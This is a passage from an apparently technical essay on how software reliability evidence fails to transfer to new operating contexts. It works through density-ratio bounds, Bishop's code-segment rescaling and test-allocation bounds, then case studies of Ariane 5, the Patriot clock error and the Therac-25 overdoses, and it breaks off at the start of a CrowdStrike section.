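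Earlier flights had provided some warning. The O-rings showed heat damage or leakage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on every colder launch. In laboratory tests after the accident, a small-scale model of the joint with a tight initial gap did not seal at 25°F, sealed unreliably at 40 to 50°F, and sealed consistently without leakage only at 55°F and above.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already knew that cold was dangerous. *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, an engineer's account at the Online Ethics Center, describes tests the company ran in March 1985, ten months before the accident. The seals lost contact with the surface for several seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. On the eve of the launch, the engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers reversed the recommendation. Robert Ebeling, one of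 the engineers, later told investigators that they were "way below our data base" and "way below what we qualified for", according to the Presidential Commission.

So the joint's record did not justify launching at 36°F, even though rubber stiffens gradually as it cools. Test results do not carry over automatically, even for physical parts. But the engineers knew that lower temperatures put the joint at greater risk, and they could examine damage that had stopped short of a disaster. The owner of a program usually has neither kind of warning. The program can leave the same clean log whether its inputs have come very close to a failure region or stayed far away.

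Temperature was not the only cause, which makes the contrast with software less sharp. One earlier flight had two damaged joints that had been at 75°F, the warmest in the commission's list. The pressure technicians used to check the joints for leaks before a flight also mattered. Field joints, the type that failed on *Challenger*, were damaged on 14% of flights after checks at 50 pounds per square inch and on 56% after checks at 200. The higher pressure was more likely to blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. The commission also listed the joint's dimensions, its materials, the reuse of parts and the forces at launch. Like many software failures, this one needed a combination of conditions, but engineers could vary many of them by degrees in a laboratory and observe how the seal responded.

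The Presidential Commission traced the booster problem to the faulty design of the joint. The failure was therefore systematic, as IEC 61508 defines the term.

| System | Discontinuous? | Would copies share a design fault? | Too many inputs to test? | How far do test results carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded lever | No | Yes | Yes | To smaller loads |
| Two-detector alarm | Yes | Yes | No | To any building |
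| Booster joint | No | Yes | Yes | To similar conditions |
| Large program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not to a different profile |

Only the large program is both discontinuous and has too many inputs to test. A design fault would be present in every copy of any of the four systems, so shared faults cannot explain the difference in the last column.

The same combination can occur without any software. Littlewood and Strigini reject the advice to "build it in hardware instead" because a purely hardware system that performs an equally complicated function may be just as hard to check. Hardware helps if it discourages designers from adding functions. A traditional thermostat uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and flips a switch at a certain temperature. It can do less than a programmable thermostat, so there is much less to test.

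### Programs that are provably continuous

Some programs are continuous, which counts against the claim that digital systems lack continuity. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012), Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman argue that computer scientists have accepted Parnas's view too readily.

Programs usually become discontinuous because they contain branches, where a small change of input can send the program down a different path. But both paths may give the same output at the point where the program switches between them. One example is a program that returns $x/2$ if $x$ is greater than 2, and $-5x + 11$ otherwise. At $x = 2$ both formulas give 1, so the output does not jump. The steeper formula has a slope of $-5$, so the program also satisfies a Lipschitz condition with $K = 5$.

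Sorting is a more useful example. Every standard sorting program is full of branches, but if each number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted output also changes by at most 1. For instance, 3, 9, 4 sorts to 3, 4, 9, and 4, 8, 3 sorts to 3, 4, 8.

Whether a program is continuous can depend on which output is considered. When a program finds the shortest route between two places, a small change in the length of one road changes the length of the shortest route only slightly, but the route may switch to different roads. In the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a budget, a tiny rise in the cost of one item can push the best set over the budget and make the total value drop sharply.

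Chaudhuri and colleagues built a tool that proves continuity, mostly automatically, by checking that the paths agree wherever a small change could switch between them. They tried it on 13 algorithms they knew to be continuous. It succeeded on 11, and for 9 of those it also found the smallest possible $K$. It handled other sorting programs but not Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm that is also continuous.

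Such proofs make random tests more likely to reveal how a program behaves, as Chaudhuri and colleagues point out. If a program satisfies a Lipschitz condition with a small $K$, its output cannot shoot up at one isolated input and return to normal at the next. According to Hamlet, one can look for jumps without knowing the correct output by comparing the outputs on either side of a branch. In practice loops make this difficult, and Chaudhuri and colleagues cite Hamlet's earlier conclusion that one cannot mechanically test a program with loops for continuity.

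The objection shows that premise 4 of the argument has exceptions, but they are limited. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, so a proof will usually cover only some of a system's modules. Their proofs also assume that the computer stores numbers with infinite precision, whereas real computers round them.

The textbook definition of continuity doesn't help with whole-number inputs. Any program that takes them is continuous, including the faulty valve function, because the only sufficiently small change to a whole number is no change. Hamlet uses a stricter definition by Rosenfeld, under which changing the input by 1 may change the output by at most 1. A program that returns its input $x$ satisfies this definition, but one that returns $x + x$ does not, even though doubling a number is not dangerous in itself. Engineers need to know how large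 $K$ is and whether a change of that size matters in the intended use.

More importantly, a continuous program can compute the wrong function. Hamlet imagines a program that should return the sine of an angle to within 5%, but always returns 1, which makes it as continuous as a program can be. It is accurate enough between about 72° and 108°, where the sine is close to 1, and wrong at all other angles from 0° to 180°. It will never fail while the angles in its present use stay near 90°, but it will fail every time if somebody moves it to a use with angles below 45°.

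A proof of continuity can support a claim of correctness if the tests cover the whole range of the new use. Suppose another program for the sine has a proven $K$ of at most 1 per radian, the same as the sine itself, and errors of up to 0.05 are acceptable. The error can then grow by at most 2 per radian away from a tested angle. If the output is exact at a tested angle, it is acceptable for at least 0.025 radians on either side. Sixty-three evenly spaced tests with exact outputs would therefore cover every angle from 0° to 180°, and the program would be reliable in any context that uses only those angles, whatever the operational profile.

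This method requires the correct output to be continuous as well. Hamlet notes that continuous specifications are important in flight control, process control and simulations of nature, but that software is particularly good at tasks where the correct output has to jump, such as playing chess or translating programs into machine code. A correct program for an alarm or relief valve also has to switch at some threshold, so its output cannot be continuous there.

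The number of tests can also become unmanageable. Testing every combination of ten inputs, each with 63 test values, would take about $10^{18}$ tests. Neural networks often compute continuous functions, but they have too many inputs for anyone to cover with a grid like this.

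## How far a change of inputs can raise the failure probability

Besides continuity, a comparison of inputs can connect an old context with a new one. If a new plant sends a program the same inputs as the old plant in slightly different proportions, the failure probability cannot change much, even if the program behaves erratically between neighbouring inputs. The comparison therefore works for digital systems as well as for levers. How much the old bound weakens depends on the inputs whose share has grown most.

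### The density ratio

Let $P$ be the old operational profile, $Q$ the new one and $F$ the failure region. The *density ratio* of an input $x$ is $Q(x)/P(x)$, or how many times more probable the input is in the new context than in the old one. Let $w$ be the largest density ratio of any input. Then no input in $F$ has become more than $w$ times as probable, so neither has $F$ as a whole:

$$Q(F) = \sum_{x \in F} \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x) \;\le\; w \sum_{x \in F} P(x) = w\,P(F)$$

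An assessor can multiply an upper bound on the old probability of failure on demand (pfd), $P(F)$, by $w$ to get an upper bound on the new pfd, $Q(F)$.

Moving the two-detector alarm from building 1 to building 2 makes readings with both detectors tripped 80 times as probable and readings with only one tripped about a fifth as probable, so $w$ is 80. The pfd rises by the full factor of 80 because the program fails only on the input whose probability grew by the largest factor. If the programmer's mistake had affected readings with only detector A tripped instead, the same move would have cut the pfd to about a fifth. The bound must allow for the worst case because a clean record does not show where the failure region lies.

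The derivation assumes that $F$ is the same in both contexts. In machine learning, *covariate shift* is a change in how often inputs occur that does not change their correct answers. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) uses the same inequality to bound how much a learned system's error can grow.

If the new context produces an input that the old one never did, $P(x)$ is zero, $w$ is infinite and the bound is useless. The remedy is to count such inputs separately. Let $N$ be the set of inputs that never occur under $P$, and let $w$ be the largest ratio among the others:

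$$Q(F) \le w\,P(F) + Q(N)$$

New inputs add their full probability to the bound, because the program could fail on all of them and still have the same old record. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) also has a separate term for such inputs, and its learning algorithm relies on that term being small.

The ratio can be unbounded even without new inputs. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives an example in which a positive quantity, which could be a waiting time, has density $e^{-x}$ in the old context and $xe^{-x}$ in the new one. Any positive value can occur in both contexts, but the ratio of the new density to the old is $x$, which has no upper limit. An assessor can still bound the failure probability by treating very large values as if they were new inputs. Values above 10 have a probability of about 0.0005 in the new context, and the ratio for the rest is at most 10, so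 $Q(F) \le 10\,P(F) + 0.0005$.

### From 1% of demands to 30%

Suppose a system that shuts down a chemical plant in emergencies has met 4,603 demands without failing, which supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 0.001 at 99% confidence. Power cuts caused 1% of those demands. The owner wants to install the same system in a second plant, where the electricity supply is poor and power cuts will cause 30% of demands. The density ratio is 30 for power cuts and about 0.7 for all other demands, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.03.

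The bound rises so much because the record contains only about 46 power cuts, and 46 successes cannot rule out a system that fails on 1 power cut in 10. Such a system would fail on 1 demand in 1,000 at the first plant and on 3 in 100 at the second.

If another 2% of demands at the second plant come from frozen pipes, which never occurred at the first, the bound rises by 0.02 to 0.05, which is 50 times the original. The actual failure probability may be lower, since the system may handle power cuts and frozen pipes perfectly.

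The calculation also treats all power cuts alike, which is justified only if the mix of power cuts is the same at both plants. If 1 power cut in 50 at the first plant came during start-up, but half of those at the second plant will, then power cuts during start-up go from 0.02% of demands to 15%, a ratio of 750. The record probably contains only one of them. Multiplying the old pfd of 0.001 by 750 gives a bound of 0.75. This is too pessimistic, because these power cuts make up only 15% of demands and so can contribute at most 0.15 to the new pfd. But the worst distribution of failures compatible with the old pfd still gives a new pfd of about 0.16, five times the figure calculated without considering the mix.

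Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, build a method of reusing software on this kind of calculation. Engineers choose mechanical parts from handbooks, where each part has a data sheet stating such things as its life expectancy. Hamlet and colleagues propose data sheets for software components too, but a single reliability figure would not suit every buyer. Instead, the developer divides the possible inputs into classes and publishes the failure rate $f_i$ for each class. A buyer who knows what share $h_i$ of the inputs will fall in each class can then calculate the component's reliability:

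$$R = \sum_i h_i\,(1 - f_i)$$

In their example, component B fails on 10% of inputs that are zero or negative, on none from 1 to 100, and on 2% of those above 100. B receives its inputs from component A, which computes $\sqrt{|x-13|}$. With the inputs they assume for A, about 76% of B's inputs are above 100, so B fails about 1.5% of the time. If A were replaced by a component that produced only negative numbers, B would fail 10% of the time. B's developer cannot know which failure rate will apply, because B's input profile depends on the other components in the buyer's system.

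Hamlet and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within each class, because people who can estimate the share of each class can seldom say anything about the distribution inside it. But their own example departs from this assumption. A tenth of A's inputs are exactly zero, so a tenth of B's inputs are a single number, the square root of 13 after rounding. This does no harm here because B's developer tested every number from 1 to 10.

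The same weighting of classes applies to a language model that performs several kinds of task. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. These mixes are illustrative, as were the evaluation's own, because nobody had measured what users ask.

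### The faults that repair leaves behind

The bound allows for a failure region made up of inputs that were rare in the old context and are common in the new one. This caution is reasonable because operation and repair tend to leave a program with faults triggered by inputs that were rare in the old context.

Suppose an owner corrects each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures with probability $\lambda$ per demand has a chance of about $e^{-\lambda T}$ of remaining after $T$ demands. After 10,000 demands, a fault with a $\lambda$ of 1 in 1,000 has almost certainly caused a failure and been corrected. A fault with a $\lambda$ of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of remaining, and one with a $\lambda$ of 1 in a million has a 99% chance. The faults still in the program are therefore mostly ones that the old profile seldom triggers.

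If the fault would cause failures with probability $\lambda'$ in a new context, its expected contribution there is $\lambda' e^{-\lambda T}$. If $\lambda'$ is 1 in 100, the fault with a $\lambda$ of 1 in a million adds about 0.01 to the new pfd, though it contributed almost nothing to the old one. The repairs gave no protection against this fault, because the owner's chance of finding it depended on $\lambda$, not $\lambda'$.

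Selection can also happen without repair. If buyers reject every product that has failed, any faults in the products they choose will rarely cause failures in the contexts where those products' records were collected.

Data from IBM show how many rare faults a large program can contain. Ed Adams examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years, and sorted the faults by how long an average user would run the product before encountering each one. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his results.

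| Average time before a user encounters the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The pattern was similar for every product, with 5,000-year faults making up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each. Across the nine products, the two groups of faults that most rarely caused failures contained more than 60% of the faults but accounted for only 2.9% of the failures.

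Suppose the owner of such a program corrected every fault except those in the two rarest groups. The program would then fail about 34 times less often than before the repairs. If a new use made the remaining faults cause failures 100 times as often, the program would fail almost three times as often as it did before the repairs.

Adams's data do not show whether moves of this kind happen, because they average over users. An average of 5,000 years could mean that every user runs the same tiny risk, or that one user in 5,000 encounters the fault every year and nobody else ever does. In the second case, a buyer whose use is unusual may face a much higher risk than the average.

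Cobb and Mills concluded from the table that tests should be drawn at random from the expected use. They calculated that this improves the mean time to failure more than 20 times as efficiently as trying to cover every path through the program, because most of the effort in path coverage goes to faults that few users encounter. This is good advice for a program whose use stays the same, but it leaves in place rare faults that a new use could trigger more often.

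### Rescaling a bound by how often code runs

A program can have too many inputs to list a density ratio for each. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) instead proposed measuring how often each part of the code runs.

He started from an earlier result by Bishop and Bloomfield about a program that its owner repairs after each failure. If the profile doesn't change, a fault that causes failure with probability $\lambda$ per demand has an expected contribution to the pfd of about $\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$ after $T$ demands. This reaches its maximum of $1/(eT)$ when $\lambda = 1/T$, because larger faults have probably been repaired by then and smaller ones rarely cause failures. A program that began with $N$ faults therefore has an expected pfd of at most $N/(eT)$, which is about 0.0004 for 10 faults and 10,000 demands.

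To adjust this bound for a new profile, Bishop divides the program into *segments*, stretches of code without branches, and makes four assumptions:

- Each fault lies in a single segment.
- A fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs.
- Every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault.
- The rates at which the segments run tell us all we need to know about the profile.

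Let segment $j$ have $L(j)$ of the program's $L$ lines, and let it run $q(j)$ times per demand under the old profile and $q'(j)$ times under the new one. The bound then grows by the factor

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L(j)}{L} \cdot \frac{q'(j)}{q(j)}$$

This is an average of how much more often the segments run, weighted by their length. Bishop illustrates it with a program of three segments of 10 lines each. The first segment always runs, then branches to one of the other two. One of these branches runs 99% of the time under the old profile and half the time under the new one.

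| Segment | Lines | Old runs per demand | New runs per demand | Lines × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Common branch | 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Rare branch | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Total | 30 | | | 515.1 |

Dividing 515.1 by 30 gives a factor of 17.2. A change in the opposite direction, from equal use to 99% and 1%, leaves the bound unchanged (a factor of 1), because the extra use of one branch exactly offsets the reduced use of the other.

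Bishop calls the equal split a "fair" test profile. If one branch leads to twice as much code as the other, it probably contains twice as many faults, so a fair profile uses it twice as often. In his larger example, 170 lines of code follow the first decision, 30 on the left and 140 on the right. A fair profile sends 3 demands in 17 to the left, and at each later decision it again divides demands in proportion to the code on each side. He then tried three very different profiles, and the factor was 1 for each.

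Real programs rarely allow a perfectly fair profile. A new use may repeat a loop more often than the old one. Several parts of the program may call the same subroutine, so changing how often one part runs changes the balance for the others. Decisions may also depend on each other. If a fair profile required a number to be above 10 half the time and above 20 90% of the time, no set of tests could achieve it.

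### Testing a reactor-trip program

Bishop applied the formula to a program, from an earlier experiment, that computes a reactor's power from several measurements and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran the program 10,000 times with each of three random input profiles. The first made all values equally likely, the second favoured central values and the third favoured extremes. He counted how often each segment ran and calculated the factor for each change from one profile to another.

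| Inputs in testing | Used with uniform inputs | Used with extreme inputs | Used with central inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Mostly extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Mostly central | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 |

After tests on central values, a move to extreme values raises the bound 346-fold. After uniform tests, the same move raises it only 1.21-fold. Much of the program's code checks whether a measurement is close to its limits, and central values seldom make that code run. Six of the 140 segments that could run never did so in the central tests. Bishop gave these an artificial rate of $1/(eT)$ to avoid dividing by zero. (For 10,000 tests this is 0.000037, but the paper prints 0.00037. If he used the printed value, the factors for central testing are too low.)

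He also calculated a limit for a move to any profile, using the highest rate at which each segment could run. The limit was a factor of about 1,059 after central tests and 6.6 after uniform ones. Tests that leaned slightly towards the extremes gave the lowest limit, a factor of 5. If the assumptions held, an owner who had tested this way could use the program under any profile after multiplying the bound by five.

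All these factors come from counting how often code ran, not from observing failures. To compare them with failures, Bishop took the program's 12 known faults, switched them on one at a time and measured how often each caused a failure under each profile. He used these rates to calculate how the failure probability would change if an owner tested and repaired the program under one profile and then switched to another. Moving from central to uniform inputs raised the failure probability greatly, but it stayed below the rescaled bound. Moving from uniform to central inputs lowered it. He published no comparison for the move from central to extreme inputs, so nobody has checked the 346-fold figure against the faults.

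A second program, which the European Space Agency used to compute antenna performance, also behaved consistently with the theory. Bishop measured 28 known faults under two profiles, for which the theory predicted factors of 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other. Two programs are a small sample, and Bishop says the theory needs testing on others.

The assumptions are a larger worry. Bishop concedes that a fault may cause more failures even if its segment runs no more often, if the new use sends that segment more of the values on which it fails. This happens to the two-detector alarm. Suppose one line checks for exactly one tripped detector and another sounds the alarm. The check runs on every reading in both buildings, but the second line runs about a fifth as often in building 2 as in building 1, so Bishop's factor is about 0.6. After 1,000 readings in building 1, the rescaled bound for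 a program with one fault would be about 0.0002, but the pfd in building 2 is 0.008, about 36 times as high.

His factor is also an average over the places the fault could be. In the three-segment program, the rare branch runs 50 times as often after the change, and a fault there would cause 50 times as many failures. The factor is only 17.2 because the fault has a two-in-three chance of being somewhere else. An owner also needs an estimate of $N$, the number of faults at the start, to get a figure from the bound.

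### Choosing tests for an uncertain profile

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, found a bound that avoids averaging and needs no estimate of $N$. They had in mind nuclear protection systems, such as the primary protection system at Sizewell B, which underwent 5,000 simulated demands. IEC 61508 requires such tests to have the same distribution as real demands, but real frequencies may be uncertain or may differ from plant to plant.

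Suppose a system has passed $n_i$ tests on each class of demand $i$, and class $i$ will make up a share $p_i$ of demands in use. If the unknown pfd for each class is $q_i$, the chance of the clean record is the product of all the terms $(1-q_i)^{n_i}$. Bishop and Povyakalo look for the values of $q_i$ that would make the system least reliable in use without making the record too improbable. At a confidence of $1-\alpha$, the record allows, to a slightly cautious approximation, any values for which

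$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The worst possibility is usually that all the unreliability lies in the class with the fewest tests for its share of use. This gives

$$\text{pfd} \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

For the chemical plant, power cuts have a $p_i$ of 0.3 and an $n_i$ of 46, and $\ln(1/0.01)$ is about 4.6, so the bound is 0.03 again. It matches the earlier bound because the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio of a class's new share to its share of the tests, which is the density ratio applied to classes.

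In their example, a system has passed 3,000 tests in five classes, which puts an upper bound of 0.001 on its failure probability at 95% confidence. The rarest class had only six tests, 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of actual use, its share has grown by a factor of 51. The old tests count as only about 59 tests under the new profile, because any larger set with the right proportions would need more than six from that class. The approximate bound rises to 0.051 and the exact one to 0.040.

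Extra tests can prevent most of this increase. Adding 300 tests to the rarest class increases the total by a tenth and limits the bound to 0.0023, even if the share of any one class grows by 10 percentage points. Adding 300 to every class increases the total by half, and the bound then stays at 0.001.

Guessing at a formula is risky here. Bishop and Povyakalo criticize an earlier proposal by Ehrenberger, which combines all the classes in a weighted sum and can give a bound that is too low. For the example with 10.2%, it gives about 0.006, far below the correct 0.040. (They print 0.0021, apparently because they left out the term for confidence, but their criticism holds either way.)

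They consider the extra testing fairly modest. With 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five tests each would add at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence. But five tests of a class are enough to maintain that bound only while the class makes up less than about 1 in 900 demands. If an assessor knew nothing about the new profile, so that any class might make up all the demands, each class would need about 4,600 tests of its own, or 230,000 for all 50.

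Partial knowledge of the new profile saves many tests. To restore the bound of 0.001 at the second chemical plant, the owner needs 1,382 successful tests on power cuts, 46 of which are already in the record, and 93 on frozen pipes. That makes about 1,430 new tests, compared with 4,603 if the owner discarded the record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also proposes keeping old evidence, but with reduced weight in a Bayesian calculation.

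Bishop and Povyakalo still assume that the chance of failure within each class stays the same, so their method would also fail when the mix of power cuts changes. They also need to know what the classes are. A kind of demand that nobody thought of has had no tests, so its full probability should be added to the bound, but the calculation leaves it out.

With a fixed number of tests, testing in proportion to expected use therefore gives the lowest bound for that use, while spreading the tests more evenly gives a higher bound that holds under more changes of use. Bishop wanted to keep realistic tests, because nobody had evaluated his theory's assumptions on realistic programs. He recommended adding tests of the code that runs least, and monitoring the program in operation to see whether its profile changes.

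An owner who relies on past operation did not choose the mix of inputs, because the previous users determined it. In most plants, ordinary conditions are far more common than extreme ones, so the operating record is likely to resemble Bishop's tests on central values.

Ladkin does not say how many of his temperature sensors' half-million hours were spent at 500°C, but suppose it was 50. In the new plant they will spend perhaps three hours a day at that temperature, or 12.5% of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also works with hours in place of tests, and at 99% confidence it gives a bound of 1 dangerous failure in about 87 hours. The old plants' record supported a bound of 1 in 100,000 hours. Restoring that figure would take about 57,600 failure-free hours at 500°C, which 100 sensors could accumulate in 24 days. But the sensors would have to receive the variety of readings that the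 new plant will produce, and 100 sensors in one oven at a steady temperature would all send the program nearly the same input.

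## Systems that worked in one setting and failed in another

In four well-documented cases, software with a good record failed under new conditions. A different part of the context changed in each case: the range of inputs, the running time, the protection around the software, or its configuration data. Engineers had also changed the software in two of the cases, which makes those two harder to interpret.

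### A faster rocket

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The previous model, Ariane 4, was flying with practically the same unit and software and had never had this failure.

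The fault was in a function that aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the launch pad. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked well.

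The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. The alignment function calculated a number related to that speed and tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large.
3. The software had no protection against this error, and its specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error of the kind.
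4. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier.
5. The main unit sent out diagnostic data. The rocket's central computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket veered, aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart, and it destroyed itself as designed.

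However often Ariane 4 flew, its record could not have revealed the fault, because on its trajectory the number stays within the limit for those 40 seconds. In the density-ratio bound, the high speeds count as new inputs that would occur on every normal flight of Ariane 5. The probability of new inputs was therefore 1, which made the upper bound on the failure probability 1 regardless of Ariane 4's record.

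The engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven variables that might cause it and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the speed-related number on Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

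Testing did not correct the mistake. The supplier tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than it would meet on Ariane 5, but never with simulated Ariane 5 flight data. Engineers simulated whole flights using a software model in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already qualified. The inquiry board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated it.

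The board also criticized the rule that shut the processor down, because it suits random hardware failures but not systematic ones.

### A clock that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated why.

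The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to operate for a few hours at each site before moving. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that in the Gulf the batteries generally stayed in one place, and the Scuds they faced flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for over 100 hours.

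Its clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, but in binary 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011...), just as one third does in decimal. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer kept only the first 23 digits after the point, which gives

$$0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20}) \approx 0.0999999046$$

So the calculated time fell behind by about 0.0000000954 seconds at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times:

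$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

After detecting a possible Scud, the radar system used the missile's speed and the time to calculate where to look next, and ignored everything outside that area. A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles per hour covers about 575 metres in 0.343 seconds, so the system looked in the wrong place and lost the missile. (GAO gives the shift as 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.)

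Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the clock started. If the clock readings at both pulses are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and the error is negligible however long the clock has run.

The error mattered because programmers had modified the software to deal with fast ballistic missiles. They wrote a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled.

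The failure therefore required changes to both the system and its context. The errors would have cancelled in the original software even after 100 hours. After one hour, the modified software would have had an error of only 0.0034 seconds, which GAO converts to a shift of 7 metres. Many successful short runs would have been weak evidence that the system would work after 100 hours.

This fault could be detected before it caused a failure, however, because the error grew steadily with running time. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots and found that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The US Army received the data on 11 February. GAO extrapolated that the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, at which point the Patriot could no longer track a Scud. Running time was thus a stress factor. The measurement at eight hours was enough to predict the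 failure, although a log that recorded only whether the system had tracked its targets would have shown no problem at that point.

The Army did not make this extrapolation during the war. Its officials assumed that nobody else ran a battery for so long, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. US commanders had declined to use data recorders themselves because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Corrected software arrived in Dhahran the day after the attack.

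An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Software without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Only eleven were in use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machines gave patients massive overdoses.

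Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer of the Therac-25, had previously built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the original hardware interlocks, which stop the beam in unsafe conditions. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all the interlocks and relied more on software. Its engineers adapted the Therac-6 software and borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

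AECL was very confident in its software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. AECL estimated the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion but did not justify the figure.

By March 1986, a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and quickly changed the entry to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software fault prevented it from detecting most changes made during that time. The turntable, which holds the equipment that shapes the beam, moved to the position for electrons, but other settings remained set for X-rays.

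The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator switched it on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, another patient at the centre received a fatal overdose in the same sequence of events.

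The fault appeared only if the operator finished editing a prescription within about eight seconds, which is easier after entering hundreds of them. The centre's physicist had to practise before he could trigger it at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist explained that speed mattered. So the context had changed even within the centre, because the users had become faster.

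The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started using the machine. The problem then disappeared for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas, he found that certain ways of editing a prescription triggered the fault. Protective circuits had prevented the beam from turning on.

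The Therac-20's record included failures but no overdoses. It was evidence about the software and the interlocks together. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam in 1 treatment in 1,000, and the interlocks miss 1 dangerous beam in 10,000. Patients then receive an overdose in 1 treatment in 10 million. If somebody installs the same software in a machine without the interlocks, the overdose rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and nobody could have predicted that increase from a count of earlier overdoses. Leveson and Turner write more generally that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

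The Therac-25's own record was also unreliable. In February 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL had investigated an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer, but had blamed a faulty switch. The Yakima hospital had no way of knowing about that accident, and recorded the cause of its patient's injury as unknown.

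AECL eventually added hardware protection to the Therac-25. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years later, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### A field that nobody had used

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions in stages. Between versions, it sends out files of rules that tell the program what to look for. It classes these files as configuration data, not code.

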